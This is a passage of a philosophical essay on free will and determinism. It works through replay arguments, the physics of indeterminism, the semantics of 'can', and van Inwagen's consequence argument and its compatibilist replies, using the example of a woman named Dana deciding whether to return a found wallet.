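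The proportion of replays in which Dana keeps the wallet might never settle. In Buchak's example, adapted to the wallet, Dana keeps it the first time, returns it the next nine times, keeps it the next 90 times, returns it the next 900 times, and so on. After 100 replays she has kept 91 wallets, or 91%. After 1,000 she has still kept only 91, or about 9%, and after 10,000 she has kept 9,091, or about 91%. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, also lists a proportion that never converges as a possible result, alongside a settled ratio and the same choice every time. If no definite chance governs Dana's choice, van Inwagen cannot call such a series unlikely.

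Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, defends the premise that Buchak rejects. Buchak's objection seems right about the original argument, which assumes there are chances in order to prove that there are. But it doesn't answer the luck problem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two worlds match until Dana chooses and then differ, we can ask what accounts for the difference even if her choice had no probability.

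Denying the chances may also conflict with physics. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for physical events, and Dana's keeping the wallet involves many of them. Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, supposes that physics gives a 90% chance that his particles will move as they would if he watered his dragon tree. He argues that if watering it is wholly up to him, physics cannot fix that figure, because fixing the probability of an act constrains him no less than fixing the act. Buchak has an answer from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result given that someone makes a certain measurement, but it gives no probability that anyone will make it. So physics might not assign a chance to every event. She admits that this is harder to maintain if a decision is just small-scale physical events of the kind that physicists study.

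### Would the replay come out the same?

Libertarians have to explain a varying result only if the result would vary, and Harris doesn't think it would. In a passage that Lemos quotes, he says we know determinism to be true "in every sense relevant to human behavior". In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that determinism is false in every sense. Kevin Mitchell is a neuroscientist, and George Ellis is a mathematician who works on cosmology.

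Their case begins with quantum mechanics. The Schrödinger equation describes exactly how the spread of probabilities for a quantum system changes while nothing disturbs it. When an interaction forces the system into one definite state, the equation gives only the odds of each state, and nothing earlier seems to settle which one occurs. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle also never has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so a replay would restore a state that was partly indefinite to begin with.

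Most physicists accept that this is real indeterminism, but deterministic interpretations survive. Bell's theorem and the experiments count against hidden variables, meaning unknown facts that would fix each outcome, only if those variables act locally. Potter and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the theorem seems to rule out hidden variables. David Bohm's theory, in which distant particles affect one another instantly, is deterministic and matches the standard predictions. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, because every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. Potter and colleagues dismiss it as no help in explaining why we experience a single outcome, though it has serious defenders among physicists. If it is true, every replay produces the same set of branches, and Dana may keep the wallet in some and return it in others.

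Even if determinism fails for particles, it might hold for brains. Pereboom thinks that small-scale indeterminacies could be arranged so redundantly that they almost vanish at the level of neurons. For Dana to have had a significant chance of returning the wallet, he says, something in her brain would have to work like a Geiger counter, which turns a single atomic event into the movement of a needle. Potter and colleagues agree that such a mechanism is unrealistic. They report little evidence that single quantum events can generally influence a neuron, and none that decisions in mammals generally depend on the firing of a single neuron.

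Potter and colleagues rely on chaos instead. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a computer simulation of the weather with its numbers cut off after fewer decimal places, and after a while the second run bore no resemblance to the first. Simulations of three black holes orbiting one another have been found to depend on differences smaller than the Planck length, which physicists often regard as the smallest meaningful distance. Chaos alone is consistent with determinism, since an exactly specified start could still have just one outcome. But Potter and colleagues argue that no real system has an exactly specified start, because a finite region of space cannot hold the infinitely many digits required. If they are right, the future of a chaotic system is open. They think that brains are chaotic and noisy throughout,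 with large molecules in a cell undergoing around a hundred trillion collisions per second.

The premise about digits is the weakest part of the argument. Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, the physicists who developed it, called it an alternative interpretation of classical physics, and nobody has measured it. But the argument doesn't need it, because chaos could also magnify quantum events if those are undetermined. Christof Koch, whom Kane cites, says that nobody can rule this out, though he does not endorse it. No experiment has shown such magnification in a human decision. When neuroscientists see the same brain respond differently on two occasions, they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from real indeterminacy and how much from causes they didn't record.

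So Harris does not know that the replay would always come out the same, and Potter and colleagues have not shown that Dana's choice would vary. Much in her brain could differ between replays without changing what she does. How much could change also depends on how far back we rewind. Small differences have little time to grow in one minute, but if we went back ten years, Dana might not be on that street.

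### From the result to free will

If we could run the replay, it would be an imperfect test of determinism. Determinism would be refuted if Dana returned the wallet even once, but it would not be proved if Dana kept the wallet in 1,000 replays. If Dana had a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning it each time, all 1,000 replays would still end the same way about 37% of the time.

To conclude from a thousand kept wallets that Dana lacked free will, we must also assume that a person acts freely only if she could have acted differently with exactly the same past and laws of nature. Incompatibilists defend this assumption with the consequence argument, which is about the past and the laws, so watching the replays adds nothing to it. A mixed result needs a further premise too. If Dana returned the wallet in three hundred replays, that would show that she *might* have returned it, which is less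 than showing that she was *able* to, and we would still need to answer van Inwagen's worry about chance.

Potter and colleagues think the interesting question is now "where does the control come from?" rather than where freedom comes from. In a companion paper, Potter and Mitchell argue that a living thing controls what it does by making the future it wants happen, out of the many that are physically possible. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary published in October 2025, objects that on this account control comes from keeping the indeterminacy in check, so the indeterminacy cannot make a choice more Dana's own.

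The objection implies that if control means bringing about what you want, then the better someone's control and the clearer their wishes, the less their replays should vary. Suppose Eli really is as honest as he says, and he returns the wallet in all 1,000 replays. Few people would take that as evidence that he had no control over what he did with it.

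## Which facts "could have" holds fixed

"She could have returned the wallet" can mean either that Dana might have returned it or that she was able to. Van Inwagen's *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) illustrates the two meanings with the sentence "You could have ended my career." If a colleague made a careless remark at a press conference, and the speaker's career survived only because the journalists were too dim to notice, the sentence means that the colleague came very close to ending it. If instead the colleague had a chance for revenge, knew about the speaker's bank account in the Cayman Islands and kept quiet, it means that the colleague had the power to end the speaker's career.

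Dennett took incompatibilists to start from the claim that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. Van Inwagen replies that this claim is about what people *might* have done, and that incompatibilists instead start from the claim that people are responsible only if they were *able* to do otherwise. They may well accept the claim about identical circumstances too, but as a conclusion. Harris builds that claim into his definition of freedom, so he assumes what van Inwagen thinks an incompatibilist should argue for.

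Van Inwagen recommends writing "was able to" instead of "could have", which removes one ambiguity but still leaves unclear which facts are held fixed. Dana was able to return the wallet in the sense that she could walk, read the owner's address and post a parcel. It is harder to say whether she was able to return it given everything about her at that moment.

### What "can" leaves out

In *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977), the linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that words such as "can" are incomplete. A full statement says what someone can do *in view of* certain facts, and speakers usually leave the listener to work out which facts they mean. "You can open by moving your knight" means that you can do so in view of the rules of chess. A traveller in London can reach Paris by plane, train or overnight bus in view of the transport available, but perhaps only by bus in view of her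 bank balance.

On this account, Dana can do something if she does it in at least one of the possible worlds where the facts in view hold. Adding facts can only remove worlds, so it never increases what someone can do. The lecture notes *Contextualism and Ability* explain a similar principle that David Lewis proposed in 1976. A man called David can speak Finnish in view of his larynx and nervous system, but on the same day he can't in view of his having no experience of Finnish and no gift for languages.

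Kratzer applied her account to a lecture by someone she calls Professor Schielrecht. He said a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is asking a senseless question, because the murderer could not have, given the whole situation of the crime, including all his dispositions. Kratzer thought the professor had misunderstood the judge, who probably meant to ask whether the man could have acted otherwise given "such and such aspects of the situation". That question isn't trivial, because the answer may depend, for example, on whether somebody was threatening him.

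Real judges don't consider the position of every molecule, so ordinary usage seems to favour compatibilism. Knowles (2025), himself a compatibilist, warns in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that this is not enough. Judges may leave out most of the facts only because nobody could know them all. If so, a judge with complete information would hold all of them fixed, and freedom would depend on ignorance. Compatibilists therefore need a reason other than ignorance for leaving facts out.

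### Three worlds

Whether Dana could have returned the wallet depends on which facts we hold fixed. Suppose that determinism is true and that there are only three possible worlds, all with the same laws of nature. World 1 is the actual world, in which Dana keeps the wallet. In world 2, the street, the wallet and the overdue rent are the same, and so is Dana's psychology, down to every belief, wish and passing mood. But some molecules in her brain are in different places, and she returns the wallet. In world 3, the surroundings are again the same, but Dana is more honest, and she returns it.

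To find out whether Dana could have returned the wallet, we decide which facts to hold fixed and check whether she returns it in any possible world where those facts hold.

| Facts we hold fixed | Worlds that remain | Could she have returned it? | The answer if world 2 does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole past and the laws of nature | 1 | No | No |
| The outer situation and Dana's psychology | 1 and 2 | Yes | No |
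| The outer situation only | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |

Deleting world 2 means assuming that anyone with exactly Dana's beliefs, wishes and moods on that street keeps the money. She then had no alternative if we hold her psychology fixed, but she still had one if we hold only the outer situation fixed, because a more honest Dana returns the wallet in world 3. The two compatibilist readings therefore agree only when psychology leaves the choice open.

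Even on the most generous reading, the answer is sometimes no. If a thief had snatched the wallet before Dana could decide what to do, she would not have returned it in any world with that outer situation, however honest she was.

### Dana as psychology describes her

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, Christian List (2012) defends the reading that holds Dana's psychology fixed and lets her molecules vary. He represents a world's history as a function *h* that gives its complete physical state *h*(*t*) at each time *t*. A second function, σ, maps each physical state to an agential state, which is the state of people and their large-scale surroundings as our best theory of human behaviour would describe them. Many arrangements of molecules give the same agential state. An action is possible for Dana at a given time if she performs it in some history whose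 agential states match the actual ones up to that time.

Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the histories of worlds 1 and 2. Under determinism they must differ physically at every moment, so they are two separate lines that never fork. But σ(*h*₁(*t*)) equals σ(*h*₂(*t*)) at every time until Dana decides and differs from it afterward, so at the level of agents there is one line that forks when she decides. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, compares this with the weather. Every air molecule may follow deterministic laws even though a higher temperature only makes a thunderstorm more likely.

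List prefers the agents' level because of how social scientists explain actions. To explain why someone keeps an appointment or votes for a populist party, they suppose that the person had several options, considered them and chose one. Adding or removing an option can change what a theory predicts people will do, even if nobody takes that option. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories in a field require, which is why we believe in electrons, so he concludes that people really have alternatives. Some critics say these alternatives only reflect how much psychology leaves out. List answers that it would be arbitrary to treat the physical level as the only real one, since ecosystems and institutions are as real as protons.

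He concedes that a deterministic psychology would undermine free will in his sense. He thinks psychology is unlikely to be deterministic, because research on genes, upbringing and social background rarely explains more than part of the variation in how people behave. This is weak evidence, because such studies record only a few facts about each person. His account holds fixed every psychological fact about Dana, and nobody knows whether all of them together would leave her choice open.

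Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is consistent but find it philosophically inadequate. Other critics mainly object to world 2. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) points out that agential facts depend on physical ones, so if we hold fixed the laws and all the physical facts about the past, only one future is possible for Dana at either level. List gets a second future by leaving physical facts out, which means letting the past differ. Other compatibilists do this openly, despite the drawbacks, but List does it without arguing for it. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, agree that his view, which he calls "compatibilist libertarianism", is a variety of ordinary compatibilism, and they think it is better for that.

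List's objection to an older compatibilist view strengthens the complaint. On that view, Dana could have returned the wallet if she would have done so had she wanted to. List objects that the nearest worlds in which she wanted to might have different conditions at the Big Bang, and that it is counterintuitive at best to call what happens there something she could have done. But world 2 also has a different physical past, all the way back. List can answer that it has the same past at the level of agents, but his critics doubt that this makes what happens there something Dana could have done.

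Alfred Mele raises the problem of luck again. In worlds 1 and 2 Dana has the same thoughts up to the moment she decides, and the difference comes from the position of molecules she doesn't control. List and Rabinowicz's distinction between possible acts and endorsed ones shows how a choice can be reasonable when others were possible, but it doesn't explain how it was up to Dana whether she made the reasonable one. Sekatskaya and Gebharter think the view can escape this problem if its defenders stop presenting it as libertarian.

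List's account also seems to make too much possible. Weir (2016), in *Relative Modality and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, notes that theories of human behaviour contain no physics, so nothing in them rules out building a perpetual motion machine. List avoids this result by admitting only histories that the laws of physics allow. Weir then describes a case that this restriction doesn't rule out, in which an earlier microscopic event makes it impossible to build a certain machine later. To adapt this to the wallet, suppose that Dana can return it only through a parcel locker, and that a microscopic fault has jammed the lock for good. In some physically possible world, the lock works, all the psychological facts are the same, and she returns the wallet. List's account therefore implies that she can return it, though every attempt would fail.

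In a simpler case from Knowles, someone is choosing between two shiny pieces of metal, one of which is gold, and which of them he can bend with his teeth depends on their microscopic properties. In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022) uses a case involving an atomic slit to argue that physical facts bear on what an agent can do. List could hold some of these facts fixed, such as the fault in the lock, while letting the molecules in Dana's brain vary. But he would then need a principle for deciding which facts to hold fixed.

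### Everything except the will

Knowles offers such a principle. He holds fixed the whole outer situation, including every atom of the lock, and leaves a gap in place of the person's will. The will includes her character, values, aims, desires and intentions. Her physical strength and her speed at maths problems belong to the outer situation. Dana could have returned the wallet if some way of filling the gap leads to her returning it. Knowles calls this *gap-agential* possibility, and it is the reading on which she still has an alternative when we delete world 2.

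He argues for it from the way people list options. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we first find out which flavours the van sells. Then we use his tastes, and perhaps his parents' instructions, to work out which one he will choose. If we had used his tastes to draw up the list, we would have nothing left to compare the flavours by. Freddy does much the same when he makes up his mind. Decision theorists also follow this order. In one of their classic problems, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the theorists list A, B and C as options before they consider these preferences.

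This also counts against List, who identifies a person's alternatives only after taking account of everything psychological. If alternatives of his kind were essential to the study of behaviour, discovering that people follow deterministic psychological laws would be a disaster for the field. Knowles finds that implausible. Researchers would presumably try to work out the laws.

Dana could keep the wallet, post it to the owner or hand it to the police. Her wish for the money affected which she chose, but the police station was open whatever she wanted. An incompatibilist may reply that Dana sees several options only because she doesn't yet know which she will choose. But some difference between an unwanted option and an unavailable one would remain even with complete knowledge. Suppose Freddy won't buy pistachio because he hates it, and won't buy mango because the van has none. Even if we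 knew everything about his tastes, pistachio would still be for sale and mango would not.

This view differs from the older one, on which Dana could have returned the wallet if she would have done so had she wanted to. If a hypnotist has made her unable to want to return it, it may still be true that she would have returned it had she wanted to, but she wasn't free to. Knowles counts the hypnotist's influence as part of the outer situation and holds it fixed, so on his account she had no alternative.

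That answer relies on a line between a person's will and outside influences on it, and Knowles can't say exactly where the line falls. He treats an addict's craving, or a compulsion to wash one's hands, as external when it overrides the person's true nature. On his view, a kleptomaniac has no excuse if stealing is part of her true nature. He has no account of what a true nature is, but he thinks everyone needs one, because everyone agrees that desires produced by hypnosis or a remote-controlled brain implant don't represent the person who has them.

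Knowles also does not say that an open option is enough for a free choice. If a chemical reaction in space has an even chance of going either way, the outer situation of someone on Earth leaves both results open, but she has no choice about which one happens.

The state of the world a million years ago is outside Dana's will by any standard, but if determinism is true, that state and the laws of nature together fix what she wants today. Holding both fixed would therefore fix her desires too. To avoid this, Knowles holds the outer situation fixed at the time of the action but lets enough of the distant past vary that her desires are not fixed. He says this exception isn't arbitrary, because the reason for leaving out Dana's desires is equally a reason for leaving out whatever would fix them. His argument therefore depends on whether the ice cream case correctly shows what to leave out.

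### The whole actual situation

Most incompatibilists hold fixed every past fact and every law of nature. Whatever is still possible is called *all-in* possible, and under determinism the only all-in possibility for Dana is what she actually does. The case for this reading is that she made her choice in her actual situation, with her actual past, character and brain state. It is hard to see how it helps her that a more honest woman would have returned the wallet.

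Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient Freedom and the Free Will Deadlock*, describe incompatibilists as often puzzled that compatibilists focus on conditions that did not actually hold. These incompatibilists think that to know whether it is fair to blame Dana, we should ask what she could have done given how things really were. Sekatskaya and Gebharter similarly suggest that a philosopher who wonders whether she could have become a biologist is wondering about herself as a particular individual, whose past is already fixed.

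Kratzer's account of "can" doesn't settle which side is right. Alex Grzankowski has argued that it helps incompatibilists, who can complete the word with "in view of the actual past and the laws of nature". Weir replies that people who accept this completion need no further argument, since it follows at once that under determinism Dana could not have returned the wallet. People who reject it won't change their minds just because someone else completes the word that way. He concludes that both sides need arguments for choosing one set of worlds over another.

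Knowles rejects two arguments for choosing the all-in set. One is that nobody can change the past or the laws, so Dana could not have returned the wallet if returning it would have required changing them. But in world 3 she changes nothing, since the past there was different all along. He accepts that there would be little point in holding the past fixed if people could change it, but it doesn't follow from their inability to change it that we must hold it fixed.

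The other argument is that a possibility becomes more real as we hold more of the actual facts fixed. If that were so, we should also hold the future fixed, which would leave only the actual world. Nobody could ever have done otherwise, whether or not determinism is true. An incompatibilist can reasonably answer that we should hold facts fixed only up to the moment of choice, because what happens next may depend on Dana in a way that the past doesn't. But this reason for leaving out the future no longer relies on the idea that holding more facts fixed is always better.

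Knowles accepts part of the incompatibilist case. Given only the laws of nature, it is possible for him to run 100 metres in 9.5 seconds, or to give an impromptu two-hour lecture on Thomas Aquinas's theory of logic. But nobody has that kind of possibility in mind when asking whether he is free to go to the shop tomorrow. The question is about what he can do in his own circumstances, so he grants that we should take the whole situation into account by default, and that anyone who leaves part of it out must give a reason.

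He thinks the ice cream van example supplies one. An incompatibilist can agree that Freddy's tastes don't belong in the list of flavours and still deny that he was able to buy every flavour on it, if the past and the laws of nature, which he could do nothing about, determined that he would buy vanilla.

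## Whether the past and the laws of nature must be held fixed

The best-known defence of holding the past and the laws of nature fixed is the consequence argument. Carl Ginet published a version of it in 1966, and Peter van Inwagen has developed it since 1975. Here "free will" means the ability to do otherwise. In van Inwagen's short statement, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So the consequences of these things, including what we do today, are not up to us either.

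In *Thinking about Free Will* (2017), van Inwagen traces the argument to a picture of a prisoner who is able to escape but is not going to. Suppose, similarly, that determinism is true and that Dana is able to return the wallet but is going to keep it. Then she is able to bring about a future other than the actual one. That future would have to break off from its past, continue a past that differed from ours all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws. Van Inwagen names the actual past "Clio" and the actual laws "Nomos", so that the names still refer to our past and our laws if Dana uses them in another possible world. He reasons that if she can return the wallet, she can get herself into a future where she could truthfully say that the present doesn't follow on from the past, that the past is not Clio, or that the laws are not Nomos. He thinks she obviously can't get herself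 into such a future.

Journals kept rejecting his first paper on the subject, he says, because the referees thought its conclusion was known to be false. Incompatibilism later became much more common. He doubts that the 59% of philosophers who favoured compatibilism in the 2009 survey all reject his argument. Many people who call themselves compatibilists now mean only that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism.

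### The proof line by line

Van Inwagen also turned the argument into a formal proof. It uses three pieces of notation:

- □p means that p is logically necessary, so that it could not have been false under any circumstances.
- p → q means "if p, then q", in the thin sense that p is not true while q is false.
- Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p.

Rule Alpha lets us infer Np from □p. For example, nobody has a choice about whether Dana either keeps the wallet or doesn't. Rule Beta lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p → q). In van Inwagen's 1983 example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in 2000, and nobody has a choice about whether, if it explodes then, all life on earth ends that year, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year.

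Let H be a complete and true description of the world at some moment before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and K the statement that Dana keeps the wallet.

| Line | Statement | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H & L) → K) | The past and the laws together guarantee that Dana keeps the wallet | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → K)) | The past guarantees that she keeps it if the laws hold | Line 1, by logic |
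| 3 | N(H → (L → K)) | Nobody has a choice about that guarantee | Line 2, by Alpha |
| 4 | NH | Nobody has a choice about the distant past | Premise |
| 5 | N(L → K) | Nobody has a choice about whether she keeps it if the laws hold | Lines 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6 | NL | Nobody has a choice about the laws | Premise |
| 7 | NK | Nobody has a choice about whether Dana keeps the wallet | Lines 5 and 6, by Beta |

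Even though the actual past and laws guarantee that Dana keeps the wallet, it doesn't follow that she keeps it *necessarily*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this inference has the same form as a well-known fallacy about fate. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true, rain tomorrow is not a necessity. Van Inwagen avoids the fallacy because his premises say not only that H and L are true, but also that nobody has any choice about them. His argument therefore depends heavily on Beta, which extends the lack of choice from the past and the laws to Dana's keeping the wallet.

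### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta, as van Inwagen had stated it, is invalid. Suppose that Dana has a fair coin in her pocket and doesn't toss it. The coin doesn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about the coin's not landing tails. But Dana did have a choice about whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it.

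To see why this refutes Beta, let p be "the coin doesn't land heads" and q be "the coin doesn't land tails". It is a truth of logic that if p is true, then if q is true, both are true, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about this. Applying Beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q). So anyone who accepts both rules has to say that Dana had no choice about whether the coin landed neither way, which is false. Since Alpha seems unobjectionable, Beta must be rejected.

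The counterexample assumes that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, hold that either "it would have landed heads if Dana had tossed it" or "it would have landed tails if Dana had tossed it" must be true. If it would have landed heads, she was able to do something that would have led to heads, even though she could not have known it. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) defends Beta on Stalnaker's theory, and adds that the counterexample also depends on how we read "no choice about".

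Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. In his later version, a truth is *untouchable* if nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that, had they done so, it *might* have been false. If Dana had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so "The coin doesn't land heads" is not untouchable and the counterexample no longer works. Van Inwagen was less confident in the new rule than he had once been in the old one. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, thinks he should have been more confident, and derives the new rule from standard principles about counterfactuals. The basic idea is that if p and "if p, then q" would both still have been true whatever people had done, out of all the things they were able to do, then q would also still have been true.

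Another repair, by Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield, replaces the two premises with one, that nobody has a choice about H and L taken together. NK then follows directly from that premise and the guarantee in line 1. The argument no longer has to combine two separate truths, but it relies more heavily on the single premise.

The argument is now valid either way. Hausmann leaves open whether the past (H) and the laws of nature (L) are beyond our control, and Lewis questions this in his reply.

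### Lewis: two ways of being able to break a law

Graham (2017), reviewing *Thinking about Free Will*, reports that van Inwagen himself calls David Lewis's "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981) the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism. Lewis presents the consequence argument as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. According to the argument, if Dana was able to return the wallet in a deterministic world, she must also have been able to change the distant past or the laws of nature. Nobody can do either, so she wasn't able to return it.

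Lewis answers that two claims need separating:

- Dana was able to do something such that, if she had done it, something would have broken a law of nature.
- Dana was able to break a law of nature, by an act that would itself have broken one or would have caused something else to break one.

Lewis thinks a compatibilist has to accept only the weaker claim. Suppose Dana decides at noon. According to Lewis, if she had returned the wallet, everything would have gone exactly as it did until shortly before noon. Then a small event, perhaps an extra neuron firing in her brain, would have broken an actual law and led her to return the wallet. Her act would not have caused this event, since the event would have come first. If she had thrown the wallet to its owner faster than light, the throw itself would have broken a law, and Lewis agrees that she can't do that.

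The phrase "would have broken a law" is loose, because a law of nature has no exceptions. In the imagined case, the laws would have been very slightly different from ours.

Van Inwagen objects that this credits ordinary people with the power to work miracles. Graham replies on Lewis's behalf that being able to work a miracle, in the ordinary sense, means being able to *make* one happen. We make an event happen either by doing something that causes it, as when someone breaks a window, or by doing something that amounts to it, as when someone raises an arm. Dana's returning the wallet would neither have caused the odd event in her brain nor been that event. Graham thinks we have firm intuitions about what people can make happen, but few if any about looser connections between their abilities and the laws.

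In his example, Alice has a button in front of her. She has no desire to press it, and she doesn't. Asked whether she was able to press it, she says of course she was. If she had pressed it, she would have wanted to just beforehand, so the recent past would have been slightly different. She was therefore able to do something such that, if she had done it, the past would have been different, yet nobody is tempted to say that she can change the past. The example leaves open whether determinism is true.

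Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button. He holds that someone who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another is unable to do the other. On his view, a person who answers the phone automatically was not able to let it ring, and free choices happen at most on the few occasions when we deliberate and find no obvious answer. If Dana thought the money clearly outweighed the reasons to return the wallet, she couldn't have returned it even if determinism were false. Dennett thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism". An incompatibilist who thinks Alice was able to press the button has to find some other fault in Graham's example, perhaps by arguing that the recent past is less securely fixed than the distant past.

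Lewis's distinction also gives two readings of Np in the formal proof. If Np means that nobody can *make* p false, lines 4 and 6 are clearly true, but Beta fails because the coin is a counterexample to it. If Np means that p is untouchable, Beta holds, but line 6 is no longer obvious. If Dana had returned the wallet, L would have been false on Lewis's account, and she may have been able to return it. In *Arguing about Free Will*, Šuster describes this distinction between two senses of unavoidability as the core of the main compatibilist response.

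### A different past or different laws

If determinism is true, no possible world with our laws matches ours until just before noon and then has Dana return the wallet. To say what would have happened if she had returned it, we have to imagine either a different past or different laws. The same is true of any other claim about what would have happened, such as "If you had struck this match, it would have lit," which requires a past or laws that would have led you to strike it. Choosing between the two is therefore a problem for anyone who uses counterfactuals, not just for compatibilists.

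Lewis keeps the whole past fixed until shortly before the choice, then allows one small departure from the actual laws. Jonathan Bennett, in a 1984 paper, kept the laws and let the past differ. Cian Dorr defends Bennett's side in "Against Counterfactual Miracles" (2016). He objects that if Lewis is right, the actual laws of a deterministic world would have been false if anything had happened differently. A physicist who had discovered the complete laws would then have to admit that they would have been false if Dana had merely posted a parcel.

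Dorr thinks that the laws would still have held, and that history would have been different all the way back to the beginning. He adds that in typical cases the difference would have been very slight until shortly before the event, so his view is less drastic than it sounds next to Lewis's small exception. A few particles would have been in different places a billion years ago, but the dinosaurs would still have died out and Dana would still have been behind on her rent.

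A compatibilist who follows Lewis therefore rejects line 6 of the proof and keeps line 4, and one who follows Dorr does the reverse. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that Lewis doesn't hold the past entirely fixed, since the odd event in Dana's brain happens before she acts. Both options are counterintuitive, because most people feel that the past and the laws of nature limit what they can do now.

Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, think that a compatibilist can let either the past or the laws vary. They give an account of "could have done otherwise" for each option, and a third for a world without determinism. In all three, an alternative counts only if it coheres with the person's "personality frame", which they base partly on desires about which desires to have. This condition is partly meant to answer the worry that if we allow exceptions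 to the laws, anything becomes possible for anyone. Dana might have returned the wallet if her passing wishes had been different, but that doesn't make every imaginable act one of her alternatives. The condition limits which different pasts or laws we consider, though an incompatibilist will still refuse to consider any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers compatibilists an explanation of why the past seems fixed. Causes come before their effects, so our choices affect the future and never the past. If time travel were possible, we might sometimes be able to affect the past too. On this explanation, the past is out of our control because we can't *cause* it to be different, and Dana's ability to return the wallet doesn't require her to do that. An incompatibilist needs a further reason for thinking that Dana can do only what is consistent with every detail of the past.

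The legal philosopher Michael Moore accepts that people sometimes have control over the past but tries to limit how much. Swenson, in *Compatibilism and Control over the Past*, argues that Moore's attempt fails and that compatibilists in general face a serious challenge in limiting this control.

### Laws as summaries

Line 6 looks different if the laws of nature don't govern anything. On a view that Frank Ramsey proposed and Lewis developed, the laws are the statements that summarise the whole history of the world, past and future, with the best balance of simplicity and detail. They summarise events without making them happen, as a league table summarises a season's results without making any team win or lose. Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, defends this view against thought experiments that John Carroll and others had offered against it.

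In "Humean Compatibilism" (2002), Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele use the view against the consequence argument. On this view, Dana's keeping the wallet is one of the facts that the laws summarise. The laws depend partly on what she and everyone else does, so they are in a sense up to us, and line 6 is false. Her act still follows from the past and the laws, but only in the way that a single result follows from a full table and all the other results.

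This is the most radical way out of the proof, because it denies that the laws force anything on Dana. Its own defenders recognise drawbacks, though. Beebee and Mele admit that it brings back a problem about luck very like the one libertarians face. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that acting freely in a deterministic world requires an ability to perform miracles. But she also argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people *do* have this ability. If the laws only record that nothing ever travels faster than light, they don't explain why Dana can't throw a wallet that fast. Beebee counts this against Lewis's view, and thinks the remedy is to explain abilities in terms of what people would do under certain conditions.

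Van Inwagen assumes that the laws limit what people can do, and most people on both sides agree. An incompatibilist can therefore argue that if the summary view implies that the laws put no limits on anyone, that is a good reason to think the view is wrong.

### Van Inwagen in 2025

Lines 4 and 6 remain in dispute, and van Inwagen (2025) offers a new defence of line 4 in *Ginet's Principle*. The title comes from Ginet's remark, "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." Van Inwagen also restates the consequence argument without N or Beta. He considers the possible worlds that might be actual if somebody did something they are able to do, and supposes that each has the same laws as our world and is in exactly the same state as ours at some moment. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything except what they actually do.

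Van Inwagen defends the assumption about the past and leaves the one about laws for another occasion. Someone who rejects the assumption about the past has to say that she can do something such that, if she did it, she might then be able to say truthfully that Clio is not the actual past. Van Inwagen thinks no one could have this ability, though he grants that people who disagree are not denying the obvious.

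Van Inwagen then returns to miracles and sets aside the question of what Dana would make happen. If he claimed, while speaking at a conference in New Jersey, that he could be in Jerusalem 30 seconds later, he would be claiming a miraculous power. Yet his being in Jerusalem at that moment would break no law, since he might have set out the day before. The claim is miraculous because, given how things now stand, he can't get there without something impossible happening first. According to van Inwagen, a determinist who says that Dana was able to return the wallet gives her the same kind of ability. A compatibilist can reply that van Inwagen would fail to reach Jerusalem however hard he tried, whereas Dana would have succeeded in posting the wallet if she had tried.

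Van Inwagen presses the point with a case about promising, which can be adapted as follows. Dana is a compatibilist who believes in determinism, and a reliable time traveller tells her that she will keep the next wallet she finds. Eli begs her to promise to return it. She wants to say that she can't honestly promise this, because she will return it only if something happens that present causes rule out. But by her own philosophy this doesn't show that she is unable to return it, so what is her reason for refusing? Van Inwagen is not sure what the best answer would be. One possible answer is that she can't sincerely promise to do what she knows she won't do, whether or not she is able to do it. A libertarian who believed the time traveller would face the same difficulty, which suggests that it comes from knowing the future and not from determinism.

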